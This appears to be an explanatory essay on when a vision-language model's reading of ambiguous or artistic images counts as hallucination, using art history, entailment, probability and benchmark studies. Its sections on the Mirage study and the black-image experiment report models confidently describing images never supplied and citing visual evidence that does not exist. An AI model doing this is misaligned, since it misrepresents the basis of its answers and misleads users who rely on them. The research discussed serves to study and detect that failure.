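# When an AI's interpretation of an ambiguous, artistic or figurative image counts as hallucination

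## What does an image leave open, and why does that matter for judging hallucination?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph and the request "describe this", the model converts the picture into numbers, combines them with the words of the request, and builds an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. The answer therefore depends on both the picture and what the model learned in training about what such pictures usually contain. Grounding is the support a statement has in the image, as opposed to in that training. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes models that give confident, often correct answers to questions about an image nobody has supplied, so those answers have no grounding at all.

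Hallucination is content in a model's answer that the input contradicts or does not support, but papers differ on whether lack of support is enough. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines it as text that is "inaccurate or inconsistent with a provided image", while *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) uses a much broader definition, content "not grounded in visual input". The choice hardly matters for most of what researchers have tested. Early work looked only for objects that a caption mentioned and the picture lacked; later work added attributes and relations. If a caption mentions a bus, two people who check the picture will nearly always agree on whether it shows one. *Robustness of Internal Signals* keeps to objects in captions partly because they give "the clearest ground-truth labels".

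The same test, "Is it in the picture?", gives a no for "the room feels tense", "she is leaving because they quarrelled" and "the dog stands for fidelity", just as it does for a bus that the model made up. The tension may come from visible posture and light, but it is not a separate object that a checker could point to. The quarrel, if there was one, happened earlier. The dog's meaning is not visible, even though the dog is.

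Existing lists of error types don't help much here. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which describes a competition in detecting hallucinations, has categories for invention, mischaracterisation, misread text and miscounting, plus "other". An annotator who objects to the faithful dog has to choose between "invention" and "other". *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a class of "semantic" hallucinations that includes incorrect interpretations of visible content, but using it requires already knowing which interpretation is correct.

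### Where the openness comes from

An image is underdetermined when its visible content fits more than one account of what it shows or means. This can happen for at least three reasons, and the reason determines what kind of evidence could decide between the accounts.

One way an image leaves a question open is by leaving out information. A photograph shows one moment from one position, so it doesn't show what happened beforehand or what is behind a door. These are ordinary facts, and people can often infer them easily. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill using photographs and video clips, with questions about prior events, hidden objects, likely outcomes and people's intentions. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks and kept 522 after three rounds of review, in which the reviewers had to agree unanimously on the answer. Twenty people then got 93.1% of the tasks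 right. So a picture can give enough evidence to settle a fact it doesn't show, at least for an attentive adult.

The 522 questions are not typical, though. Reviewers threw out about two thirds of the tasks in the first round, mostly because the answer was already visible or because people did not agree on it. Many everyday questions about photographs would presumably be rejected because people disagree on the answer. Guo and colleagues interpret their results on motives as agreement with the annotators' judgement, not as the truth about the people in the pictures.

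Other images have several valid readings even though nothing is missing. In the duck-rabbit drawing, the same two strokes can be a beak or a pair of ears. Neither a wider frame nor an interview with the artist would settle which animal it is. Both "a duck" and "a rabbit" are correct answers, and the mistake would be to insist on one and deny the other. Paintings can be open in a looser way. No single interpretation of Botticelli's *Primavera* has won acceptance, as Munsterberg discusses in *Iconographic Analysis*. The art historian Martin Kemp proposed that it began as a delightful ensemble on the months of spring, perhaps as a gift for a wedding in 1483, and that some privileged viewers could also have given it a high philosophical significance. Those readings are compatible. When two readings exclude each other, Munsterberg writes, the historian and the reader have to decide which is more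 convincing.

Some meaning depends on convention or context. A skull in a seventeenth-century still life is a reminder of death, but nobody could learn this by looking harder at the skull. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) uses the classical distinction between icons, which refer by resemblance, and symbols, which refer by a learned code. A painted skull does both. Robert Campin's *Mérode Altarpiece*, a fifteenth-century Annunciation, includes a pot of lilies. In a passage that Munsterberg quotes, the art historian Erwin Panofsky concedes that nobody could infer from this one picture that the lilies are more than "a nice still-life feature". Viewers know from hundreds of other Annunciations that they stand for chastity. Panofsky would accept a symbol if it belonged to an established tradition, if texts or ideas of the period supported it, and if it suited the particular artist. All of that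 evidence lies outside the picture, so anyone who applies the phrase "not grounded in visual input" strictly would have to mark a correct account of the lilies as a hallucination.

### Levels of content in art history and library science

In 1939, Panofsky published his best-known tool, a division of pictorial content into three levels. He introduced it with an everyday scene, quoted at length in *On the Construction and Sources of Erwin Panofsky's Iconology* (Konečný, 2021), in which an acquaintance lifts his hat in the street. Someone who sees a gentleman removing a hat has already identified an object and an event, and may also be able to tell from the manner of the gesture whether the man is in good humour. Panofsky counts both as primary or natural meaning. That the gesture is a greeting is secondary or conventional meaning, because recognising it requires knowing a Western custom, which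 he traces to armed men taking off their helmets to show peaceful intentions. What the gesture reveals about the man's personality is intrinsic meaning.

Panofsky applies the same levels to art in the extracts that Critique of Archaeological Reason's *Erwin Panofsky* reprints, using Leonardo's fresco as his example. The fresco shows thirteen men around a dinner table (primary), the men represent the Last Supper (conventional), and the work can serve as a document of Leonardo's personality or of the Italian High Renaissance (intrinsic). Panofsky adds that artists are often unaware of the intrinsic meaning, which may even contradict what they intended.

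Librarians needed something similar so that people could search for pictures by subject. According to Christensen's *Rethinking Image Indexing?* (2017), Sara Shatford, later Shatford Layne, brought Panofsky into their field in 1986 and added a distinction between what a picture is *of* and what it is *about*. In *Subject Access to Art Images*, Layne gives an example that poses a problem for anyone checking captions for hallucination. A fifteenth-century French illumination, *The Destruction of Jerusalem*, is of a French city of the painter's own day and its inhabitants, but it is about first-century Jerusalem, the emperor Titus and his soldiers. "Roman soldiers besiege Jerusalem" is the right caption, even though a viewer could not identify anyone in the picture as Roman by their appearance.

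Panofsky and Layne classify mood very differently. Panofsky puts the "peaceful atmosphere of an interior" on his lowest level, along with the furniture. Layne asks whether Frederick Evans's photograph of the nave of Wells Cathedral is about "peace or timelessness or oppressive severity", and treats the answer as so subjective that a cataloguer might do better to leave it out. She raises the same possibility for any subject that depends heavily on the viewer's background. If two careful schemes differ this much, annotators will probably not agree about mood without instruction.

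Christensen objects that librarians turned the levels into separate categories, when Panofsky meant a continuous process in which a guess about the higher meaning can change what the viewer takes the lower one to be. *Describing art* argues that the model suits art in the Western academic tradition but ignores or misrepresents work from other periods and cultures. Still, Getty's *Subject Matter*, a guide for cataloguers, recommends a simplified version, and *VULCA-Bench* (2026) extends the scheme to five levels for testing vision-language models: visual perception, technique, cultural symbolism, historical context and philosophical aesthetics. According to *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), common benchmarks cover only the first two of these levels. They include POPE, a widely used test of whether models report objects that aren't there,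 so a good POPE score doesn't show how a model interprets the lilies.

### One photograph and four claims

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows two wine glasses on the table, one overturned, and a suitcase by the door. Here are four things a model might write about it.

"There are two glasses" is a description, a statement that anyone can check by looking. The bus test works on it.

"Someone is about to travel" is an inference, a statement about a fact that is not visible, based on what is visible and on background knowledge. It is true or false, and the owner of the kitchen could say which. The suitcase is weak evidence for it, because people put suitcases by doors when they are leaving but also when they come home. A hedge such as "may be" would fit that evidence better.

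"The picture is about separation" is an interpretation, a statement about what an image means, expresses or symbolises. No fact about the household would settle it the way a train ticket would settle the question of travel. The interpretation would still hold if the couple were happy, or if the photographer had arranged the scene with borrowed glasses. It still depends on the picture, because the pair of glasses, the fallen one and the suitcase all fit it much better than they fit "the picture is about the pleasures of cooking". "The kitchen feels desolate" is also an interpretation because it concerns what the picture expresses, although Panofsky would have put it a level lower.

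"The photographer had just divorced" is an unsupported fact. Its theme is close to that of the interpretation, and a fluent paragraph can move smoothly from one to the other, but it is a claim about a real person's life, and nothing in the picture bears on it. The sentence would be fine if the model also had an interview in which the photographer talks about the divorce. A model given only the picture has made the claim up, even if it happens to be true.

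Neither of the simple definitions sorts these claims correctly. If a hallucination is only a claim that the image contradicts, the divorce doesn't count as one, because no photograph of a kitchen could contradict it. If it is any claim about something not visibly there, the divorce counts, but so do the journey and the separation. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces a shift in the field towards judging an answer against a plausible world instead of against the input alone. By that standard the journey is acceptable, but the divorce may be too, since a photographer's divorce is also plausible.

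### How reliably models see

All of this assumes that the glasses and the suitcase are really there. Any mistake in the description carries over into the interpretation based on it, and someone who reads only the interpretation may never notice. Panofsky wrote, for example, that a male figure with a knife represents St Bartholomew, but that if the knife turns out to be a corkscrew, the figure is not St Bartholomew.

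The best models now perceive images well on easy questions, though not with full consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, some with images and some text-only. The tasks include counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to succeed consistently across variants and repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text.

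These error rates don't describe ordinary photographs. Each family grew from a question that at least one of five models got wrong in early trials, so the set leans towards things models find difficult. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) selected more strictly, keeping only questions that three people had all answered correctly and then removing those that models already handled. The best model solved 65.6% of the remaining 2,876, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough, and no model got beyond 27.5% on counting. Models should be reliable at recognising two glasses on a table, but they are probably less reliable on small details that carry the meaning, such as whether the second glass has fallen or only stands at an angle.

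*Humanity's Sixth Sense* shows how such errors can lead to wrong inferences. On its still images, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 55.6%, compared with 94.1% for people. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause, for stills and video together, and attributed 53% to perception and 41% to inference about things not shown. The largest single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, which they classified under inference. If it were classified under perception instead, perception would account for about three quarters of the failures.

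*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from Elorian, a company that helped build the test, gives the example of a photograph of people around a light aircraft in a hangar. The question is whether they are visitors or crew preparing the aircraft. A viewer can tell from the open access panels that they are crew, but the best-scoring models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each answered "visitors" in all three tries. Nobody can tell from that answer alone whether a model missed the panels or saw them and failed to infer anything from them. A lenient reader would accept the answer because it reads like a judgement about a social scene, on which reasonable people can differ. The same could happen with the kitchen picture. If the suitcase is really a toolbox, "the picture is about separation" loses most of its support, but a reader couldn't detect the mistake from that sentence alone.

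## What separates a justified inference from an invented detail?

A model can correctly identify the suitcase and the fallen second glass in the kitchen and still claim too much. "Someone is about to travel" and "the photographer had just divorced" both go beyond what is visible, but most people would accept the first, at least with a hedge, and reject the second. A rule that explains the difference could take at least four forms. It could require the image to entail the claim, so that the claim must be true if the picture is accurate. It could require only that the image make the claim probable. It could accept whichever claim best explains what is visible. Or it could require the speaker to point to the visible evidence.

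### What the image entails

The strictest of these rules is also the easiest to turn into a labelling task. *Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pairs photographs with sentences and gives each pair one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the image gives enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is true, "contradiction" if it gives enough to conclude that the sentence is false, and "neutral" otherwise.

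The kitchen photograph entails "there are two glasses on the table" and contradicts "the table is empty". The claim about a journey is neutral because the suitcase doesn't prove it, but the claim about the photographer's divorce is neutral too. The neutral label means only that the image doesn't settle whether a claim is true, so it covers claims with strong evidence as well as claims with none. These labels therefore separate the journey from the divorce no better than the two simple definitions of hallucination did.

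The notation is also stricter than the wording, because ⊨ leaves no room for doubt, while "enough evidence" does. Under strict logic, the photograph might not even entail two glasses, since they could be plastic. Annotators, however, accept a claim when the evidence seems sufficient, so the entailment rule, as people apply it, already contains an unstated threshold of probability.

Careful people disagree about when an image justifies an inference. Xie and colleagues took sentences that crowdworkers had written to go with captions in an older text-only dataset, and replaced each caption with the photograph it described. A photograph shows more than its caption mentions, so many of the old labels no longer fitted. For *e-SNLI-VE*, Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to relabel the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, and only about 62% stayed neutral. Three of the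 researchers also labelled 100 random pairs independently, and all three agreed on only 54. The ambiguity came partly from emotions in faces, matters of taste ("the sign is ugly") and vague words such as "crowded".

Models also have trouble with the neutral class. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 Vision, on a corrected version of the data. The model reached 83.3% accuracy overall but did worst on neutral pairs.

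### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers on text summarisation face the same problem, and the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination come from their work. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source document, and extrinsic if it adds something a reader could not infer directly from it. Paraphrases and information a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

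They then had three annotators mark the unsupported words in summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had one summary by a journalist and four by different systems. By this measure, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained a hallucination, mostly because the journalists had added background that the articles lacked. The best system had a similar rate, 73.1%, but over 90% of its hallucinations were false. So judging summaries by this rate alone would rank the journalists slightly below a system whose additions were mostly false. Maynez and colleagues concluded that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

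*Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives a simpler version of the distinction. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a claim that can't be verified from it. If a document reports an earthquake in 2020, a summary that dates it to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds a flood contains an extrinsic one. These categories correspond to "contradiction" and "neutral", but the simpler version drops the exemption for inferences. Nobody can use the kitchen photograph to verify the journey, so under the simpler version the journey is as much a hallucination as the divorce. Under the original version it might be exempt, depending on what "can infer" means, which Maynez and colleagues left largely to the judgement of trained annotators.

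### How probable the image makes the claim

One way to spell out "can infer" is to say that the image has to make the claim probable enough. Bayes' rule shows how to work this out:

odds after seeing the clue = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the clue appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Odds of a:b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b). The numbers below are invented.

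Suppose that for every kitchen where someone is about to leave on a journey, there are twenty where nobody is, so the prior odds of travel are 1:20. Suppose a suitcase stands by the door in 60% of the kitchens where someone is about to travel and in 1% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 60, so seeing a suitcase raises the odds to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If boarding passes are ten times as common when someone is about to travel, even among kitchens with a suitcase by the door, then also seeing a boarding pass on the table raises the odds to 30:1, or about 97%.

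The claim that the couple who live here are separating has prior odds of 1:200. The whole scene has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the odds to 1:10, or a probability of about 9%. The picture makes a separation much more likely, but still improbable. This calculation doesn't apply to the interpretation "the picture is about separation", because that isn't a claim about events in the household.

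An everyday example shows a flaw in the rule. If 95% of kitchens have a fridge, and a photograph of a kitchen shows only the table and the door, there is a 95% chance that a fridge is out of shot.

| Claim | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is about to travel | 1:20 | 60 | 3:1 | 75% |
| The same, after adding a boarding pass | 3:1 | 10 | 30:1 | 97% |
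| The couple are separating | 1:200 | 20 | 1:10 | 9% |
| There is a fridge out of shot | 19:1 | 1 | 19:1 | 95% |
| The photographer had just divorced | 1:200 | 1 | 1:200 | 0.5% |

The fridge is more probable than the journey, although the photograph provides no evidence for it. A model that mentioned a fridge would be reporting what kitchens usually contain, which is the mistake that object hallucination tests are meant to catch. So a claim needs support from the image, which the likelihood ratio measures, as well as a high probability. The image makes the separation claim much more probable, for example, but a model that asserted it would still be wrong ten times out of eleven. How probable a claim must be before a model can state it without a hedge depends on how serious a mistake would be.

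In practice nobody knows these ratios. If people coming home left suitcases by the door in 6% of the other kitchens, the ratio for travel would fall from 60 to 10, and the probability would fall to one in three.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) estimated something similar for text in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. For each name, date or number in a machine-written summary, one language model estimated its probability from the rest of the summary alone, and another estimated it with the article as well. They assumed that the article would barely raise the probability of a false addition. A classifier that used both probabilities and a check of whether the item appeared in the article correctly judged whether an item was factual 91% of the time, compared with 81% for word overlap alone.

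Cao and colleagues also labelled 2,838 such items by hand. About 15.5% were additions that turned out to be true, and 14.8% were additions that were false or that nobody could confirm. Maynez and colleagues found a far worse record, perhaps partly because they judged whole summaries, and a single error makes a whole summary false. The same comparison should work for images, using the probability of a claim with the picture and without it. But the probabilities would come from the model, so if its estimates of what kitchens contain were distorted, the ratios would be distorted too.

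### The best explanation

People looking at a photograph usually ask what would explain what they see, rather than multiplying odds. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, collected 363,000 examples from 103,000 images. For each example, a crowdworker drew a box around a clue, described it, and wrote down what it suggested. Wet pavement suggested recent rain, and nametags suggested that the people wearing them didn't know each other. The workers rated 31% of their inferences as definitely true, 51% as likely and 18% as possible. Other workers checked a sample of 17,000 and accepted 97.5% as reasonable. Most of these inferences would be neutral under the entailment rule, and Hessel and colleagues note that even the "definite" ones can fail, since pavements get wet in other ways.

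In the kitchen, a coming journey explains the suitcase but not the fallen glass. "They quarrelled over the wine and one of them is leaving" explains the suitcase, the fallen glass and why there are two glasses. But it must be less probable than the journey, because it adds a quarrel to someone leaving. Richer stories generally explain more and are more likely to be false. A model that learned to write satisfying explanations would presumably favour the quarrel, so this rule is dangerous without a minimum probability.

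Whether an inference is justified also depends on which rival explanations come to mind. The suitcase might be on its way to the attic, and a cat might have knocked over the glass. *AbductiveMLLM* (2026) describes a system that generates candidate explanations with a language model, selects among them, and then uses an image generator to steer the answer towards visually plausible ones. If the cat is not among the candidates, the later steps are unlikely to find it.

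This rule suits interpretations better than the probability rule does. "The picture is about separation" can't be assigned a probability, but it explains why someone might choose to photograph these things together, and a viewer can compare it with other readings by how well each explains that choice.

People often disagree, however, about which explanation is more plausible. In a second test, Hessel and colleagues had raters score about ten candidate inferences for each marked region. Raters agreed on how to order two candidates about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the best model matched people about 64% of the time. The candidates were deliberately hard to separate, because an earlier model had scored all of them above the inference a person had written.

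### Facts that would change the verdict

New information can undermine a good inference, even if the image stays the same. Such inferences are called defeasible. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of people sitting around a rectangular table. "They have a work meeting" is a sensible inference until someone adds that the people are toddlers.

Zhang, Jing and Gogate (2024), in *Defeasible Visual Entailment*, applied the idea to images. They call a new fact a strengthener if it makes a person find a claim more likely and a weakener if it makes the claim seem less likely. The fact must be consistent with the image. For a photograph of a brown dog running through grass, the claim is that the dog is chasing a rabbit. "The dog is a hunting dog" strengthens this, while "The ball bounces once" weakens it. Their dataset has almost 97,000 such facts, half of each kind, and starts from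 pairs that the older text dataset had labelled neutral, so it adds some structure to that broad class. When three people rated 812 model-written facts on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot", their chance-corrected agreement was a high 0.80. People may agree more easily on whether a fact helps a claim than on how plausible the claim was to begin with. *Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters-or Double-Down* (2025) extends the task to video clips.

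Sometimes an inference from an image is justified only by the text that comes with it. Bai and Pezzelle (2025), in *If I feel smart, I will do the right thing*, tested models on cases where neither the picture nor the text is enough alone. One example combines a baseball scene with the words "If I feel athletic", and the right continuation is to play baseball with friends. The best of four models, BLIP-2, chose correctly 75.7% of the time, compared with 79.0% for people. Any rule for identifying hallucination therefore has to consider everything the model received, text as well as image.

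Defeasibility alone doesn't separate the justified kitchen claim from the invented one, though, because new evidence could weaken either. An airline tag with yesterday's date would weaken the journey claim, and a wedding anniversary card addressed to the photographer would weaken the divorce claim. A more useful test is whether removing something from the picture would weaken the claim. The journey claim loses its support if the suitcase is erased, but removing things from the kitchen wouldn't affect the divorce claim, because nothing there supported it.

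### Pointing to the evidence

Under the remaining rule, the speaker must say which visible thing the claim rests on. This gives sensible results for the kitchen. A model can point to the suitcase for the journey, and to the suitcase and both glasses for the interpretation, but it has nothing to point to for the fridge or the divorce. A checker can also apply this rule without knowing whether anyone really left. People seem to be good at this kind of matching. In Hessel and colleagues' study, one person matched inferences to the regions that had prompted them with 92.3% accuracy over 101 images.

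But a claim can satisfy the rule even when the evidence doesn't support it. "The fallen glass shows that the photographer had just divorced" cites a real glass, but it is still a bad inference. Assessing the inference also requires a likelihood ratio, or at least a rough judgement of whether the fallen glass would be any less likely if the photographer were happily married.

Evidence may also be spread over a whole scene. In one of Hessel and colleagues' examples, chipped paint and rusted umbrella poles suggest that nobody takes this beach furniture in at night, but these clues aren't enough without the beach around them. A text-only model given accurate descriptions of the clues predicted human judgements of plausibility less well than the best model with images. Mood is probably an even harder case because it has no single object behind it.

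More seriously, models can cite evidence that doesn't exist. Pitta and colleagues replaced their photographs with plain black images and had the untrained version of their model label the sentences. Accuracy fell only from 44.5% to 36.0%, and the model labeled 84% of the pairs "entailment". For the sentence "2 basketball players", its explanation described two people in basketball jerseys. The model's explanations for the black images scored about the same as those for the real ones on an automatic measure of similarity to human explanations. An explanation that mentions visual details is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image.

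Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, used an image-editing model to erase one object at a time from 4,183 photographs, producing 31,373 edited versions. They then asked models to list the objects in the original and edited pictures. One model, InstructBLIP, correctly reported a small tennis racquet near a child's leg, but still reported it after the racquet had been erased. Villa and colleagues call this a hidden hallucination, because the original answer looked right but didn't depend on the racquet. On pictures where the edit had removed the only object of its kind, precision (the share of listed objects that are really there) fell by an average of 8.05 percentage points for the five models that had done best on the originals.

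These were models from the early 2020s, and in some cases the result can be read more charitably. If the edited picture still shows people playing tennis, it is reasonable to infer that there is a racquet somewhere nearby. The mistake would then be to list the racquet among the things the model can see. After the edit, the model could still justifiably say "they are probably playing with racquets", but not "there is a racquet by the child's leg".

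### Correct answers with no image at all

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from street scenes to medical scans, without supplying any images. The models should have pointed out that the images were missing. Instead, leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt included the kind of extra instructions that evaluators often add.

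Many such answers are right. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image and video understanding, both with and without the visual input. Without it, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of that is luck, since one of the tests consists of yes/no questions about radiology images, and random guessing would get about half of those right. They also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions, it outscored the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain that result, so the wording of the questions and the patterns in the test must have revealed a good deal about the answers.

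GPT-5.1 was less accurate when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its score fell in 23 of the 30 subjects on one university-level test and rose in five. They suspect that a model answering as if it had the image uses hidden regularities that it does not use when told to guess, but they have not examined the mechanism directly.

They also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image, which left only about a quarter of the questions in each of three tests. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy *with* images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full set and below the 20% expected from random choice among the five options. The filter removes questions the models guessed correctly by luck as well as those whose text gave away the answer, and it probably keeps many whose wording points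 to the wrong answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model learned nothing from the microscope images.

### Should a lucky guess count as faithful?

A guess about an image can be true without being based on what the image shows. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief, but the same method will give the wrong time an hour later. Similarly, a model that answers from what similar pictures usually show will be wrong about the unusual ones, which are often the ones people need help with. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, a confident diagnosis is a serious fault even if it happens to fit the patient.

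Users mostly want true answers, which is one argument for leniency. Another is that a good writer may add things the source doesn't contain, as the journalists' summaries show, but the journalists knew those things and could have said how. A model can do something similar by writing "kitchens usually have a fridge, so there is probably one out of shot". General knowledge justifies that claim, though the photograph doesn't, and the wording makes this clear. "A white fridge stands in the corner" presents the same expectation as an observation. If a white fridge does stand there, the sentence is true, but the model has still misrepresented its evidence. A single hallucination label can't record both facts, so a checker needs to ask separately whether a claim is true and whether the image supports it.

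It is harder to establish whether a particular answer came from the image. *Mirage Probes* compares a model's answers with and without the picture and labels them mirage-like if they match and use similar words. It treats the label only as a proxy, because a model might use the image properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. The paper also suggests that a model may produce ungrounded answers either from the question's wording alone or from something like a false picture that it forms internally. In the second case, rewriting the questions to remove giveaways would not be enough.

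In the kitchen example, we can test the inference by erasing the suitcase from the image and asking the model again. If it still predicts a journey, it probably wasn't relying on the suitcase the first time, even if the prediction was correct and a taxi was waiting outside.

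## What should a model say when an image has several valid readings?

A question such as whether someone in the kitchen was about to travel has one true answer, but the duck-rabbit can correctly be read as a duck or a rabbit. A model therefore has to decide how to respond as well as what to say the image shows. It can commit to one reading, list the readings, hedge, ask what the user wants, or decline.

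Committing to one reading gives the shortest answer, and it works well when that reading is far more probable or when the difference doesn't matter. But a user who hasn't seen the picture never learns that there was another. Listing the readings suits a picture with two or three valid ones. It works less well for a painting with dozens, because a list gives a weak reading the same standing as a strong one.

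Hedging is appropriate when information is missing, so "probably a dog" is a good answer if the animal is half hidden behind a fence. But "possibly a duck" is a poor description of the duck-rabbit because it suggests that a better view would settle the matter. If a model hedges everything, the reader also can't tell which claims are weak. A model can instead give a description that is true under every reading, such as "a line drawing of an animal's head", but this omits the drawing's most interesting feature, that it can be seen as either animal.

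Asking the user a question helps when they have the missing information, such as which of two people they mean. It adds a turn to the conversation, and it is pointless if the user knows no more than the model does. Declining to answer gives the user the least help, but it makes sense when acting on the wrong reading could do serious harm. Even then, the model can usually describe the picture and withhold only the advice.

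### What models do with bistable drawings

The duck-rabbit is a bistable image, meaning people can see it in two ways but generally only one at a time. Two other classic examples are the Necker cube, a wireframe that viewers can see from above or below, and Rubin's vase, whose outline also forms two facing profiles.

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, collected 29 bistable images and made 116 versions of each by changing the brightness or adding a tint. They also rotated each image in steps of ten degrees. They tested twelve models, all now several generations old. In the main test, the researchers supplied two labels, such as "a duck" and "a rabbit", and calculated which one the model made more probable, without having it write anything. In a second test, the models described the images freely.

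Most models clearly preferred one reading, usually the two faces, the cube seen from above and the duck. Most of their written descriptions mentioned no more than one reading. Changing the brightness or tint had little effect on most models' preferences, even at the maximum setting, which left a monochrome image. Rotation had a larger effect, and so did wording for at least some models. For a picture that can be seen as either a face or a beggar, replacing "beggar" with the rarer word "panhandler" made the models favour the face much more strongly.

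Models trained on the same images but with different language models often favored different readings, so Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute much of the preference to the language model's priors. Those priors influence which of two supported readings the user gets.

The models' preferences also differed from people's. Three students reported which reading they saw first, but that is too few to establish much. An older experiment, in which 70 people looked at eight versions of Rubin's vase, provides a better comparison. They favoured the vase in two versions where the faces formed a continuous background, and the models did not.

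Two studies from 2026 looked at what happens inside such models, again using small open ones. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, measured how probable different continuations were after the words "I see a". With the duck-rabbit upright, the duck was more probable in the five main models, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more probable. Adding "It's Easter" to the request also shifted probability towards the rabbit. But when the picture plainly showed only a duck, such hints had almost no effect. So in these models the wording influenced which of the readings supported by the image was more probable, but it didn't create new ones.

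Takatsuki and colleagues also generated 50 new pictures that change from one animal to another when rotated, so that the models couldn't rely on having seen a famous drawing in training. Even near the angle where the two readings were equally probable, the models gave only about 10% of the probability to answers naming more than one animal. For a picture of a duck beside a rabbit, they gave such answers at least 98%. The models also counted one object in the ambiguous pictures and two in the side-by-side ones.

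The request may partly explain why the models gave only one reading. The standard request was to list every animal in the image, and "a duck and a rabbit" would normally mean two animals. The correct answer, "one drawing that you can see as either", doesn't fit a list. But the models also tended to give a single reading when the researchers asked for a general description, so the request can't be the whole explanation.

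Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, collected 40 captions for each of 83 bistable pictures from one model, LLaVA-1.6. For 38 pictures, the captions strongly favoured one reading. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions committed to neither, as in "a wireframe drawing of a cube". When Agate asked a forced-choice question about those ten, such as whether the cube was "viewed from above or from below", the model committed to a reading for all of them. Its answers on the Necker cubes split about evenly. The neutral captions had been true, if not very informative, but the forced-choice question didn't offer "either" as an answer, and the model gave something like a random guess instead.

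Agate also examined the part of the model that processes the image, looking for features associated with each reading. Features for both readings were active for 50 of the 69 pictures he could test this way, including all 12 versions of the duck-rabbit, whose captions nearly always mentioned only the duck. The second reading seems to get lost later, when the model produces words. If that holds for other models, better instructions or training on how to answer might help more than better vision.

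Current commercial models may do better on the famous drawings because they recognise them. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named three classic illusions correctly in all 20 attempts at each. Four models failed all 80 of their combined attempts at the much less familiar Watanabe illusion. None of these illusions is bistable, but the duck-rabbit is at least as famous as the three classics. A model that gives both readings of the duck-rabbit may be repeating what people have written about it, so a newly made drawing would be a fairer test.

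It is also hard to tell from a model's answers that it has skipped a reading. A common method is to ask the same question several times and treat differing answers as a sign of uncertainty. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that this underestimates uncertainty about ambiguous images, because the model encodes the image too confidently and so gives similar answers. They propose asking the same question about slightly altered versions of the image and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. The duck-rabbit shows why this could work, since a small rotation can bring out the rabbit. The kind of alteration matters, though, because the changes of brightness and tint in the 2024 study would not have brought out the rabbit for most models.

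### When the question is ambiguous and the image is clear

If a photograph clearly shows a red mug and a blue mug, the question "What colour is the mug?" has no single answer because it is unclear which mug the user means. The user can resolve this.

*IRIS* (Madinei, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to resolve ambiguous questions about images without asking the user to clarify. Ten participants each asked a question aloud about each of 50 photographs. For 40 of the photographs, they had to ask a question that could refer to more than one object. The system took the points where the person had looked within a second of starting to speak, marked them on a copy of the photograph, and gave the model both the original and the marked copy. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 35.2% to 77.2%. On the clear questions it rose from 83.0% to 86.0%, a difference that could be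 chance. The method failed when, for instance, someone's gaze fell between two doors.

Gaze would be less useful for the duck-rabbit, where both animals occupy the same place. It might still reveal which one the person sees, because people look at different parts of the drawing depending on their reading. Takatsuki and colleagues found that a red circle drawn near the rabbit's mouth or the duck's beak shifted the models' readings in a similar way.

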